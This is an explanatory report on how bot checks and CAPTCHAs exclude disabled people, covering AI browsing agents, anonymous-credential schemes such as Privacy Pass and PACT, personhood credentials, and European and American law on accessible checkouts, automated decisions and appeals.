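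The main argument against exempting disabled people from blocks on AI agents is that an agent costs the site just as much when a disabled person uses it. An exemption would also be hard to run. Bot operators would claim it too, and asking for proof would force people to disclose a disability, which some CAPTCHA services already require.

A site could avoid both problems by admitting any agent that stays within roughly human limits. It might allow each account a generous number of page loads per hour and one order at a time, and ask the user to confirm the payment with a passkey. Many blind users want to approve important steps anyway, and the confirmation would give the shop evidence if the customer later disputed the order. The confirmation should not be a CAPTCHA, which would bring back the barrier the agent helped the person avoid.

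A limit of one order per account wouldn't be enough for concerts that sell out in seconds, because the fastest agents would still get the tickets. The seller could accept requests for an hour and then draw lots, which would also be fairer to people who browse slowly without an agent.

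## Anonymous tokens that vouch for a person

Someone who passes a check on one site normally has to pass another on the next, even if the first was hard for them. An anonymous token can let the second site accept the first check without letting the sites link the two visits. Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify announced a plan for such tokens, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), in June 2026. PACT, which so far exists only as a set of drafts, would also let a site limit how much each visitor does instead of guessing whether the visitor is human. This could help many people whose browser or movements look unusual, but it would do much less for people no organisation can vouch for.

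### How Privacy Pass hides the connection

Privacy Pass, which began as a way to spare Tor users some of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs, has two stages. The browser first proves something to an issuer, for example that its user has solved a CAPTCHA, and receives a batch of tokens. It later gives a website one of these tokens so the user doesn't have to solve another CAPTCHA. Mozilla explains that the website can't trace the token back to the user, even with the issuer's help.

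This works because the issuer approves each token without seeing it. Small numbers show the idea:

1. The browser picks a secret token, 7, and a random blinding number, 3. It sends the issuer their product, 21.
2. The issuer multiplies 21 by its secret key, 5, and returns 105.
3. The browser divides 105 by 3 and gets 35, which is the token multiplied by the key.
4. On a later visit, the browser presents 7 and 35. The issuer confirms that 7 × 5 = 35 and adds the token to a list, so that nobody can spend it again.

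The issuer saw only 21 and 105 while approving the token. With ordinary numbers, it might notice that 21 is a multiple of 7, and the browser could find the key by dividing 105 by 21. The original protocol avoids both problems by multiplying points on an elliptic curve. Undoing a multiplication there is practically impossible without knowing the number used, and any blinded value could hide any token.

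Privacy Pass mostly saves people from repeating a check. Suppose a blind person meets 20 audio CAPTCHAs in a month and each attempt has an independent 43% chance of success, the rate in the 2009 study. Solving all 20 would take about 47 attempts on average. If each solved puzzle earned ten tokens, the person would need to solve only two, in about five attempts on average. But someone who can't solve audio puzzles at all would never earn a token.

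Apple, Chrome and the search company Kagi already use Privacy Pass within their own services, where a few parties have agreed in advance who issues tokens and who accepts them. Using it across the open web is harder. If a site could see which of 20 issuers had given a browser tokens, there would be about a million possible combinations, enough to help identify that browser. Issuers also can't easily cancel tokens they have handed out, so a site has little control over a visitor who starts to abuse them.

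### One VPN subscriber, three steps

PACT is meant to solve both problems by splitting the work between two kinds of organisation. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes the design, called MoLE. An anchor already has a relationship with the user, such as a subscription or a login, and vouches for them with a cryptographic endorsement. A moderator, often the site itself, sets the site's limits. It accepts the endorsement and issues a credential in return, which holds a hidden balance.

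Consider a woman who reads a newspaper through a VPN. She shares an internet address with thousands of strangers, so the newspaper keeps showing her CAPTCHAs. PACT might work for her as follows, with invented numbers:

1. She logs in to her VPN provider's website. The provider acts as an anchor and gives her browser two endorsements for the month.
2. She opens the newspaper's site. Its moderator accepts endorsements from her VPN provider, an email service, a bank and a phone company. Her browser proves that it holds an endorsement from one of the four, without revealing which, and receives a credential with a balance of 20.
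3. As she reads, her browser presents the credential. The moderator asks whether the balance is at least 1 and learns only yes or no. It then raises or lowers the balance and returns a replacement credential, which it can't link to the old one.

Her browser would do this in the background. She would see fewer CAPTCHAs, and the newspaper could limit her use separately from that of strangers who share her IP address.

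A moderator can change a balance it can't see. One standard technique hides a balance *b* in the number *C* = *g*^*b* × *h*^*r*, where *g* and *h* are public and *r* is a random secret. Multiplying *C* by *g*^5 adds 5 to the hidden balance, and whoever does the multiplication learns nothing about *b*. The browser can separately prove that *b* is at least 1 without revealing *b*.

Repeated yes-or-no answers could still identify someone. A dishonest moderator might give every visitor a different starting balance, then subtract 1 and ask again until the answer changed. The number of questions would reveal the starting balance, which would identify the visitor. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore want browsers to limit how many times they answer during a visit.

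### Why everyone starts with the same balance

An anchor's name can be sensitive, since the anchor might be a dating site, a trade union or a clinic. Hiding the name from the moderator keeps it private, as long as the moderator accepts more than one anchor. But the moderator then can't give a bank's customers a higher starting balance than people with a free email account, because it can't tell them apart and different balances would reveal the anchor. According to Mozilla, moderators will in practice have to base the starting balance on the weakest anchor they accept.

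Each endorsement can become a separate credential. Schlesinger and colleagues calculate that an abuser who holds *E* endorsements, and can make *X* requests with each credential before a moderator cuts it off, can make *X* × *E* requests in total. If each credential allows 20 page loads before its balance runs out, someone who wants to copy a million pages from the newspaper needs 50,000 endorsements. If every anchor grants two endorsements per account, that means 25,000 accounts, and the copier will choose email accounts, which would cost $1,250 at 5 cents each, over VPN subscriptions, which would cost $125,000 at $5 each.

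The newspaper could drop the email service from its list and start everyone at 200 page loads. The copier would then need 2,500 VPN subscriptions, which would cost $12,500, ten times as much as before. Readers with an endorsement could load ten times as many pages, but those who qualified only through their email account would have nothing to present. Schlesinger and colleagues describe this as a choice between excluding honest users and admitting malicious ones, and leave it to whoever deploys the system. An operator makes much the same choice when setting the threshold of a bot score.

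### A visitor with no qualifying account

Suppose a blind man reads the newspaper on a public library computer. He has no subscriptions and no relationship with any anchor the newspaper accepts, and the library deletes all browser data every evening.

Mozilla suggests that a site could give him a credential after a CAPTCHA, a new registration or a login through another company. The system would then fall back to "today's experience rather than locking the user out". For him, that may mean an audio puzzle, which he has failed many times. If he solves one, the credential could save him from further puzzles until the library's computer deletes it in the evening.

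The VPN subscriber isn't guaranteed access either. A credential may be only one of several things a site considers, and Schlesinger and colleagues write that it "does not entitle the Client to admission". The newspaper could accept her credential and still refuse her because of her browser fingerprint.

### Limits instead of judgements

The idea behind PACT is its most promising part for people wrongly flagged as bots. Mozilla argues that bots do harm because they can work on a far larger scale than people. If a site can limit how much each visitor does, it doesn't need to know who they are or whether they run approved software.

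A switch user who clicks without moving a pointer might load 30 pages an hour. Under a limit of 100 pages an hour, it doesn't matter if a visitor has no pointer movement, a rare browser or a screen reader that simulates mouse presses. A bot that stays below the limit also gets in, but it does the site little harm, so the site no longer has to tell the two apart.

A limit meant for one person might also wrongly block a family that shares one computer, or a researcher who opens hundreds of articles. But the site can tell them exactly what they did and how long they have to wait, which is much harder with a bot score.

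Even a small amount of fraudulent activity can be a problem for some sites. Westwood calculated that a few dozen false responses can tip a close poll, and anyone could collect that many endorsements cheaply. One fraudulent bank account can also do serious harm. Pollsters need to know that each answer comes from a different person, and banks need to know who their customers are.

AI browsing agents fit fairly easily into a system of limits. An agent can present its user's credential, and the site can't tell from the credential alone whether the user or the agent is browsing. The user then bears the consequences of what the agent does. This could work well for a blind person whose agent fills in forms, but an agent that opens 50 pages to compare train tickets might use up its user's balance and leave them unable to browse directly. Alternatively, the agent's operator could run its own anchor,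 and sites could decide whether to accept it.

### How unusual behaviour could still count

PACT still allows judgements about behaviour, though limits could replace them. In Mozilla's description, a moderator can reward behaviour that looks benign and penalise suspicious activity, and each moderator sets its own policy. One moderator might count only page loads, while another might lower someone's balance whenever a behavioural detector flagged their pointer movements.

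In a hypothetical scheme, a credential starts with a balance of 20, gains 1 after a normal visit and loses 5 after a visit the detector flags. If the detector wrongly flags a share *p* of a person's visits, the balance changes by an average of 1 − 6*p* per visit. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the person gains an average of almost a full point per visit. At 10% the balance still usually grows, but at 25% it falls by an average of half a point per visit and runs out after about 40 visits. If the detector flags every visit, the balance runs out after four.

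The balance therefore lets a person keep access after an occasional wrong flag, which a single pass-or-fail check doesn't. But if the detector wrongly flags more than one in six of their visits, their balance can be expected to eventually run out, excluding them.

If a detector mistakes someone's hand tremor for a sign of a bot, that person's access to other sites could also be reduced. A moderator may serve many sites, in which case good behaviour on one improves access to all of them and bad behaviour reduces it. Mozilla points out that websites can already do this with shared accounts, but PACT would make it easier and would work for people who never log in.

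A person who had another endorsement could use it to start again. Someone with a bank account, a phone contract and three subscriptions might have several chances, but a person with only one qualifying account might have to wait for its anchor to grant another endorsement.

The privacy protection makes such problems harder to find. The moderator can't look up a complainant's past visits, because it can't link them, and it can't easily check whether disabled people lose points faster than others. Browsers could help by showing users their balance and when it fell.

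The same errors might affect anchors. Mozilla wants browsers to send encrypted reports of which anchor they used, so that a moderator could learn how much abuse each anchor's users caused without identifying anyone. If a detector wrongly penalised screen reader users, an anchor with many blind members would look like a source of abuse, and the moderator might drop it.

A moderator could avoid most of this by lowering balances only for countable actions, such as page loads, messages sent or wrong passwords entered. A person may still have an innocent reason for a high count, but the count doesn't depend on how they move a mouse.

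### One credential per person

Personhood credentials are stricter and better suited to polls and other uses where each person should count once. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) proposed them in *Personhood credentials*. An issuer, such as a government or another trusted institution, gives each eligible person at most one credential. The holder can then show a website that they are a real person without revealing their name. World ID is an existing system of this kind that relies on iris scans, but the paper's proposal doesn't require biometrics.

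The credential produces a different pseudonym on each site. A discussion forum could therefore stop one person from opening a hundred accounts, but it couldn't compare pseudonyms with a dating site to find the same person there.

| | Privacy Pass | PACT | Personhood credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the holder shows | They passed an issuer's check | An accepted anchor vouched for them, and their balance is high enough | An accepted issuer enrolled them as a person |
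| What limits abuse | The number of tokens issued | A balance that changes with behaviour | One credential per person from each issuer |
| Whether the site can recognise a returning visitor | No | Not from the credential | Yes, by a pseudonym for that site |

Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, partly so that no single institution controls who counts as a person. This loosens the limit on credentials per person, because someone who enrols with three issuers can hold three. A forum that accepts all three issuers would have to allow up to three accounts per person, which is probably fine there but less so in a vote.

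The paper discusses exclusion as one of the main challenges, along with free expression, the power of issuers and resistance to attack. Some people lack the documents an issuer asks for, and others don't trust the issuer or can't use the technology. Several issuers help only if they exclude different people. If three issuers each turn away 10% of the population independently, one person in 1,000 is left without a credential. If all three ask for a passport or a similar document, they may turn away the same 10%.

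PACT requires less of people, since a paid subscription may be enough. However, one option in the drafts closely resembles personhood credentials. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes a way to use digital identity documents that people already hold. The browser proves that it has a valid document from an accepted issuer without revealing the document's contents, and each document works once per period. This could help someone who has a digital driving licence but no subscriptions.

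### Who gets to vouch

According to a critical post on the technology blog rud.is, the cryptography is sound, but the power to issue tokens matters more. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare all have commercial reasons to prefer a few large issuers. The post likens PACT to Web Environment Integrity, Google's abandoned device attestation scheme, because a small group would again decide who is legitimate.

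The drafts partly address this. Any website with suitable information about its users could become an anchor, unlike in a scheme where only a device's maker can vouch for it. Each moderator would choose which anchors to trust. Because anchors and moderators are separate, a small site could set its own limits without having millions of account holders.

Still, several features of the design favour large anchors. A moderator can't see which anchor let an abuser in, so it has reason to accept only well-known ones, and Mozilla admits this could create new gatekeepers. The common starting balance gives the moderator another reason to leave out weak anchors. Browser makers may also disable an anchor until enough people use it, because a small group offers little anonymity. Moderators also have reason to grow, since one that covers more sites learns more about visitors and can punish abuse more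 effectively. Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge this remaining risk.

The blog also warns that tokens could become compulsory without anyone deciding that they should. At first, a token only saves its holder from solving a puzzle. As more people get tokens, bots make up a larger share of the visits without them, so each site treats those visits a little more harshly. Eventually, a person without a token can get into very few sites.

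As a partial defence, *MoLE Protocols* recommends that browsers sometimes decline at random to present a credential when a site asks for one but doesn't require it. Suppose 98% of people have credentials and their browsers decline 5% of the time. About 6.9% of human visits would then arrive without a credential, instead of 2%, so a site that blocked such visits would turn away over three times as many legitimate ones. This should help keep sites usable without a credential, but it can't stop a site from requiring one.

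rud.is calls for a promise never to penalise visitors without tokens, an appeals process for anyone refused one, and exceptions for uses such as accessibility tools. The promise would be hard to enforce, because a site could keep it formally and make its CAPTCHA harder. An appeals process seems more practical, at least for anchors that refuse an existing customer.

### Selling tokens

Anything that gets a bot past a check can be sold. According to rud.is, token farms, brokers and hijacked browsers are likely to supply bot operators with tokens. In the newspaper example, the copier needed 5,000 endorsements, which would cost $12,500 through new VPN subscriptions. If existing subscribers sold their spare endorsements for 5 cents each, the cost would fall to $250.

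Anchors can make resale harder by granting so few endorsements that most people have none to spare. Moderators can cut off a credential at the first sign of abuse. Limits also restrict how much a buyer can do with each purchase, whereas a bot that passes an ordinary CAPTCHA may load thousands of pages. These measures make abuse more expensive but don't end it, and granting fewer endorsements also gives honest people fewer chances to start again.

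rud.is predicts that issuers will respond to resale by tying tokens to approved hardware, which would bring back device attestation. They don't have to, because an anchor can count endorsements against an account or a subscription. But hardware is harder to fake than a free account, so the temptation will probably grow if resale becomes common.

### People without phones, papers or subscriptions

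The anchors Mozilla mentions include phone numbers, email addresses, paid subscriptions and accounts in good standing. Many people have at least one. Those with none probably include some homeless people, recent immigrants and older people who seldom go online, and they may also struggle with the fallback.

A public library could also vouch for its cardholders by giving them endorsements, and a disability charity could do the same for its members. PACT would suit a charity particularly well because the website wouldn't learn which organisation had vouched for someone. Members therefore wouldn't have to reveal a disability, as they may have to with an accessibility account. The charity would know that a member had received an endorsement but not where they used it.

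For this to work, moderators would have to accept the charity, and enough people would have to use it to satisfy the browser makers. Several charities could share one anchor to reach the required number of users. They would also need to give members a simple way to load their endorsements onto a borrowed or public computer. Otherwise, the man in the library would lose his endorsements every evening.

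### Drafts without a trial

Cloudflare published a post on limiting bots and agents with anonymous credentials in October 2025. In May 2026 it hosted a three-day workshop on PACT in London. Schlesinger (2026), reporting on the workshop, wrote that its highest priority was to reduce friction for users by letting sites reuse a check they had already passed elsewhere. The public announcement followed in June. TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026) reported that the partners planned to submit the protocol for standardisation.

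The first drafts appeared on 6 July on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. They are individual submissions with no formal standing and expire on 7 January 2027 unless their authors renew them. Schlesinger and colleagues call the protocols "not final" and leave some of the cryptography to a document that was still incomplete. The architecture draft's section on measuring abuse by anchor is only a placeholder.

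The workshop's participants had planned an informal side meeting at the IETF's July gathering in Vienna. IETF (2026) lists five formal sessions there on possible new work, and MoLE isn't among them. The IETF has since set up a mailing list to discuss the design, but not a working group, which would normally develop a draft into a standard.

At the end of July, *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) already advised site owners to decide how they would treat people and agents. No public trial appears to have followed, so it is unknown what share of people would have an endorsement, how often honest users would run out of balance, or whether disabled people would run out more often than others.

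## Legal rights to an alternative, an explanation and an appeal

Suppose a blind woman in France tries to order groceries online. The shop's invisible bot check wrongly flags her, she fails the audio CAPTCHA that follows, and she can't complete the order. European law probably entitles her to a checkout she can use, and it may entitle her to an explanation. If she lived in the United States, she could sue over the checkout but would have no general right to an explanation. No court in the EU or the United States appears to have ruled on whether a CAPTCHA broke accessibility law, so these conclusions are partly inference.

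### What European shops must make accessible

Since 28 June 2025, the European Accessibility Act, a 2019 directive, has required many consumer services to be accessible to disabled people. These include online shops, consumer banking, e-books, phone and messaging services, and the websites and apps of passenger transport companies. The duty falls on the business that provides the service, so a shop can't avoid it by using a CAPTCHA made by Google. The directive specifically requires online shops to make their identification, security and payment functions accessible when these are part of the service, and a bot check is plausibly a security function.

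Companies usually show that they comply by following EN 301 549, a European technical standard that incorporates WCAG. The standard also prohibits systems from relying on one particular biological characteristic as the only way to identify users. A bank app that accepted only a face scan would break this rule. Adding a fingerprint option would satisfy it but wouldn't help a customer who can use neither. Luken (2026), in *France's major court decision supporting digital accessibility under the EAA*, links to news that a new version of the standard came out on 2 September 2026.

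In Luxembourg, accessibilite.public.lu warns that a contact form may count as an electronic communication service under the new law. Any public or private organisation could then face sanctions for an inaccessible CAPTCHA on its form. This is a broad reading of the law by an official website, not a court.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), service companies with fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet below €2 million are exempt, and larger companies can claim an exception if they document that a change would fundamentally alter their service or impose a disproportionate burden. A supermarket chain would struggle to justify an inaccessible puzzle on these grounds if it could confirm doubtful orders by email.

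### The order against Carrefour

On 4 June 2026, the judicial court in Caen, France, issued an order against the supermarket chain Carrefour. The claimants were apiDV and Droit Pluriel, two French disability organisations (GetWCAG, 2026). *CAPTCHA and Accessibility* (Baniquid, 2026) uses the order to argue against CAPTCHAs. The article appears on the website of OOPSpam, which sells a spam filter to replace them.

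According to Taylor Wessing, the barriers included missing image descriptions, poor colour contrast, badly labelled links, misused HTML and incompatibility with assistive technology. Neither Taylor Wessing nor the accessibility companies that analysed the order mention a CAPTCHA or an identity check, so the order seems to concern general accessibility rather than verification.

The reasoning could still help someone blocked by a CAPTCHA. Carrefour argued that it already met 71% of the criteria in France's accessibility standard, and the court replied that a shopping site "cannot be merely a little accessible, it must be fully accessible". It gave Carrefour six months to comply, with a penalty of €500 for each day after that. Silktide's *Second EAA ruling 4 June 2026* (2026) reports that Carrefour planned to reach 100% by the end of 2026, about four weeks after the deadline. That delay would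 cost Carrefour roughly €13,500, which would do little to deter a company of its size.

Carrefour also wanted the court to consider only whether disabled people could use the site in practice. The court refused and insisted on a detailed assessment of each criterion. This approach hurt Carrefour, but it could also hurt blind customers in a CAPTCHA case, because WCAG sets no minimum success rate for a puzzle.

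Customers of smaller shops may have less protection. In May 2026, a court in Lille accepted that the website of Auchan's online subsidiary was inaccessible but dismissed the claim. It applied a €250 million turnover threshold from an older French disability law instead of the €2 million threshold in the law that implements the directive. BCLP's *Understanding French website accessibility laws* points out that national courts must interpret domestic law in line with EU directives as far as possible, which supports using the lower threshold. The claimants have appealed.

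The woman could also complain to France's consumer authority, the DGCCRF. It has begun checking shopping sites and expects its first results in early 2027, according to Deboisière (2026), in *Accessibilité numérique*.

### American lawsuits and settlements

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 forbids businesses open to the public from discriminating against disabled customers. These businesses must provide aids for effective communication, unless doing so would fundamentally alter the service or impose an undue burden. The act doesn't mention websites, and courts disagree about whether it covers businesses that exist only online. BCLP's *Online retailers beware* (2017) contrasts a ruling that applied the act to the food delivery company Blue Apron with the stricter approach of four federal appeals courts, which look for a connection to a physical place. A retailer with physical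 stores is therefore easier to sue than one that sells only online.

A federal judge in California ruled in June 2021 that the restaurant chain Domino's had violated the ADA and state law with its inaccessible website, according to LFLegal's *Another Big Win in the Domino’s Pizza Accessibility Saga* (2021). A judge in New York let a blind customer's claim against an online seller proceed and favoured "the more expansive interpretation" of the act, Bloomberg Law's *Blind Woman’s Accessibility Suit Against Website Can Proceed* (2025) reports. Under this part of the ADA, private claimants can win legal fees and an order to repair the site, but not damages, which some state laws allow.

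Baniquid counts 3,117 website accessibility lawsuits in federal courts in 2025 and writes that many involve CAPTCHAs, but doesn't name any of them. The clearest commitments on CAPTCHAs come from settlements. LFLegal's *MLB Accessible Website Agreement* reproduces a 2009 agreement between Major League Baseball's internet company and three organisations of blind people. If the company used a CAPTCHA, it had to make reasonable efforts to add a security measure that blind people could use, and to let the organisations test new measures. The organisations had 15 days to respond, and disagreements went to a dispute process.

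The definition of "reasonable efforts" excused the company from anything that would "compromise the security of any aspect" of the site. The company could therefore have rejected an easier audio puzzle because bots might solve it too. The agreement lasted two years, and the company admitted no violation. A settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, described in LFLegal's *Web and Mobile Accessibility Settlements*, had stricter terms. It required any alternative to a visual CAPTCHA to be "equally effective" and usable by blind people. Neither settlement binds other companies.

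Identity checks have also led to disputes. Equal Entry's *States Need to Pay Attention to Oklahoma Mobile ID App Accessibility* discusses a case about a state identity app. To take a selfie in the app, users apparently had to follow 21 dots on the screen, which a blind person can't see.

In Britain, an Uber Eats courier named Manjang claimed that the company's face checks racially discriminated against him. Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver’s biometric ID verification discrimination case* reports that he got his account back in the settlement, which left the legal question undecided.

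American claimants also lack an agreed technical benchmark. In a court filing, the Department of Justice wrote that it did not endorse WCAG as the "appropriate or necessary standard" for private businesses, according to Mondaq's *DOJ throws wrench into proposed ADA website accessibility class settlement*. State and local governments must follow a set standard, but the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved their deadlines back a year, to April 2027 for those serving 50,000 people or more and April 2028 for most others.

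### When a bot score counts as a decision about someone

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person state their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

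Often one company calculates the bot score and another refuses the customer. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a similar arrangement, in which a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from the German agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the only company able to explain the score would not have had to do so.

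A shop that blocks everyone with a low reCAPTCHA score is in much the same position as that bank. It sees only the score, while Google knows how it was produced. But a shop that also considers a customer's order history relies less heavily on the score. Google might also argue that it only handles the data on the shop's behalf, which would leave most of the duties with the shop.

The effect must also be serious enough. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, this depends on whether a decision affects someone's circumstances or choices, lasts a long time, or leads to exclusion or discrimination. The table shows how this test applies to several refusals.

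| What the automated check did | Significant effect? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closed the account through which a driver works | Yes | An Amsterdam appeal court ruled this way against Uber in 2023 |
| Restricted a social media account that its owner used for work | Yes | An Amsterdam district court ruled this way against X in 2024 |
| Refused a phone contract or bank account | Probably | Both are hard to live without |
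| Blocked one grocery order | Probably not, if another shop delivers | The loss is small and brief |
| Showed a puzzle that the person solved | No | The person lost only a few seconds |

The woman's claim would be stronger if the same detector blocked her at every supermarket that delivers to her home. Each refusal would still be minor, but together they would exclude her from a basic service. It is unclear whether a court would consider their combined effect, but focusing on the detector's score, as the Court did in SCHUFA, at least allows her to argue that it should.

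In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for operators to justify automatic refusals, though customers could still ask for human review. The change does not appear to be in force yet.

### What the company has to explain

If Article 22 applies, the woman can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her as a poor risk. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the credit check had actually used her data to reach the result. Telling her how different data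 would have changed the outcome could be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not.

For a bot score, that might mean telling the woman that her browser had no cookies, that the check recorded no pointer movement, and that she would have passed if she had been logged in to an account more than a month old. She could then log in next time. An answer such as "our systems detected unusual activity" would not meet the Court's standard.

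She also has a general right to a copy of her personal data, which may include the score. But if the shop holds only an internet address and a session number, it may be unable to tell which records are hers. The GDPR then largely excuses it from answering unless she supplies details that identify her records. Someone who never had an account therefore has reason to keep a note of the time of the refusal and any reference number on the block page.

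US federal law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but it gives people no general right to an explanation of automated decisions. New California rules, which companies must follow from January 2027, let people ask how automated systems contributed to important decisions about finance, housing, education, work and health care, but the rules don't cover a blocked grocery order.

### Typing rhythm as biometric or health data

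The GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data that a company uses to identify a particular person. Biometric data includes behavioural characteristics, so a bank that recognises customers by their typing rhythm needs a special justification, such as explicit consent. A detector that uses typing rhythm only to distinguish people from bots probably doesn't need one, because it isn't used to identify the person typing.

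Health data receive the same protection, whether or not a company meant to collect them. In October 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy were health data, even though the customer might have bought them for someone else. A site that labelled a visitor's pointer movements as tremor would almost certainly hold health data too. A CAPTCHA company with a list of accessibility accounts probably would as well.

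Raw key timings are less clearly health data, because they are only weak evidence of illnesses such as Parkinson's disease. If all such weak evidence counted, nearly all behavioural data would be health data. A sensible dividing line is whether the company infers illness from the data or could easily do so, but the Court has not ruled on typing data.

Some American states protect certain biometric data. Washington's health privacy law covers typing rhythms that contain identifying information. Illinois requires written consent for scans of "hand or face geometry", which might include the 21 hand points in Google's gesture test.

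Regulators have also acted against CAPTCHAs on privacy grounds. In 2023, the French data protection authority fined the scooter rental company Cityscoot €125,000, partly because it used reCAPTCHA without users' consent. If a site needs consent for its CAPTCHA, people who refuse need another way to access the site.

### Appeals against a suspended account

Suppose a discussion platform lets the woman in but later suspends her for posting like a bot. When a hosting service suspends an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks its terms, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it to give the user a statement of specific reasons. The statement must set out the facts, mention any automated detection and explain how to challenge the decision.

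Platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and may not rely on automation alone to decide them. A user who loses a complaint can go to a certified dispute body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. Small companies are exempt from the complaint and dispute rules but must still give reasons for their decisions.

These rights fit content disputes better than false positives. A platform could argue that it suspended a user for how she operated the account rather than for anything she posted, though that argument seems weak if the platform relied on her posts or profile. The Commission's public database of statements of reasons also has a category for inauthentic accounts, which suggests that platforms are expected to report these suspensions.

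A more troublesome exception lets platforms remove "deceptive high-volume commercial content" without giving reasons. If a detector mistakes a small trader's saved replies for spam, the trader may get no explanation. Platforms must still accept complaints about these removals, but it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reason.

Someone blocked by a check at registration is in a worse position. She has posted nothing for the platform to judge and has no account to suspend, and the platform may not even have an email address where it could send reasons. The DSA's complaint rules therefore probably don't cover her. They also don't cover a bank, or a shop that sells only its own goods. She would have to rely on accessibility law or on Article 22 of the GDPR, which can apply to a refusal to enter into a contract.

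In the United States, no general federal law gives suspended users a right to appeal, and a law known as Section 230 shields platforms from many lawsuits over the accounts they remove. A disabled person could still bring a claim under the ADA if the check itself was inaccessible, but the same dispute over whether the ADA covers online-only businesses would apply.

### Explanations that could help attackers

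Site operators reply that a detailed explanation would teach bot developers what to change. This is a serious objection to revealing exact thresholds, because if a site announces that it flags keystrokes less than 20 milliseconds apart, a developer can set the bot to wait 21. The objection is weaker when the site gives only a general reason, such as pointer movement. A bot developer can discover that by trial and error over thousands of visits, while a refused customer may have only one or two attempts.

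Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. National law may not rule out access to all trade secrets in advance. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam court found that secrecy did not justify denying an explanation to drivers who had lost their work because of an automated system.

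California's new rules favour operators more, because a business may leave out trade secrets and information that would weaken its ability to resist fraud or security attacks. A bot detection company could claim these exceptions for most of what it knows.
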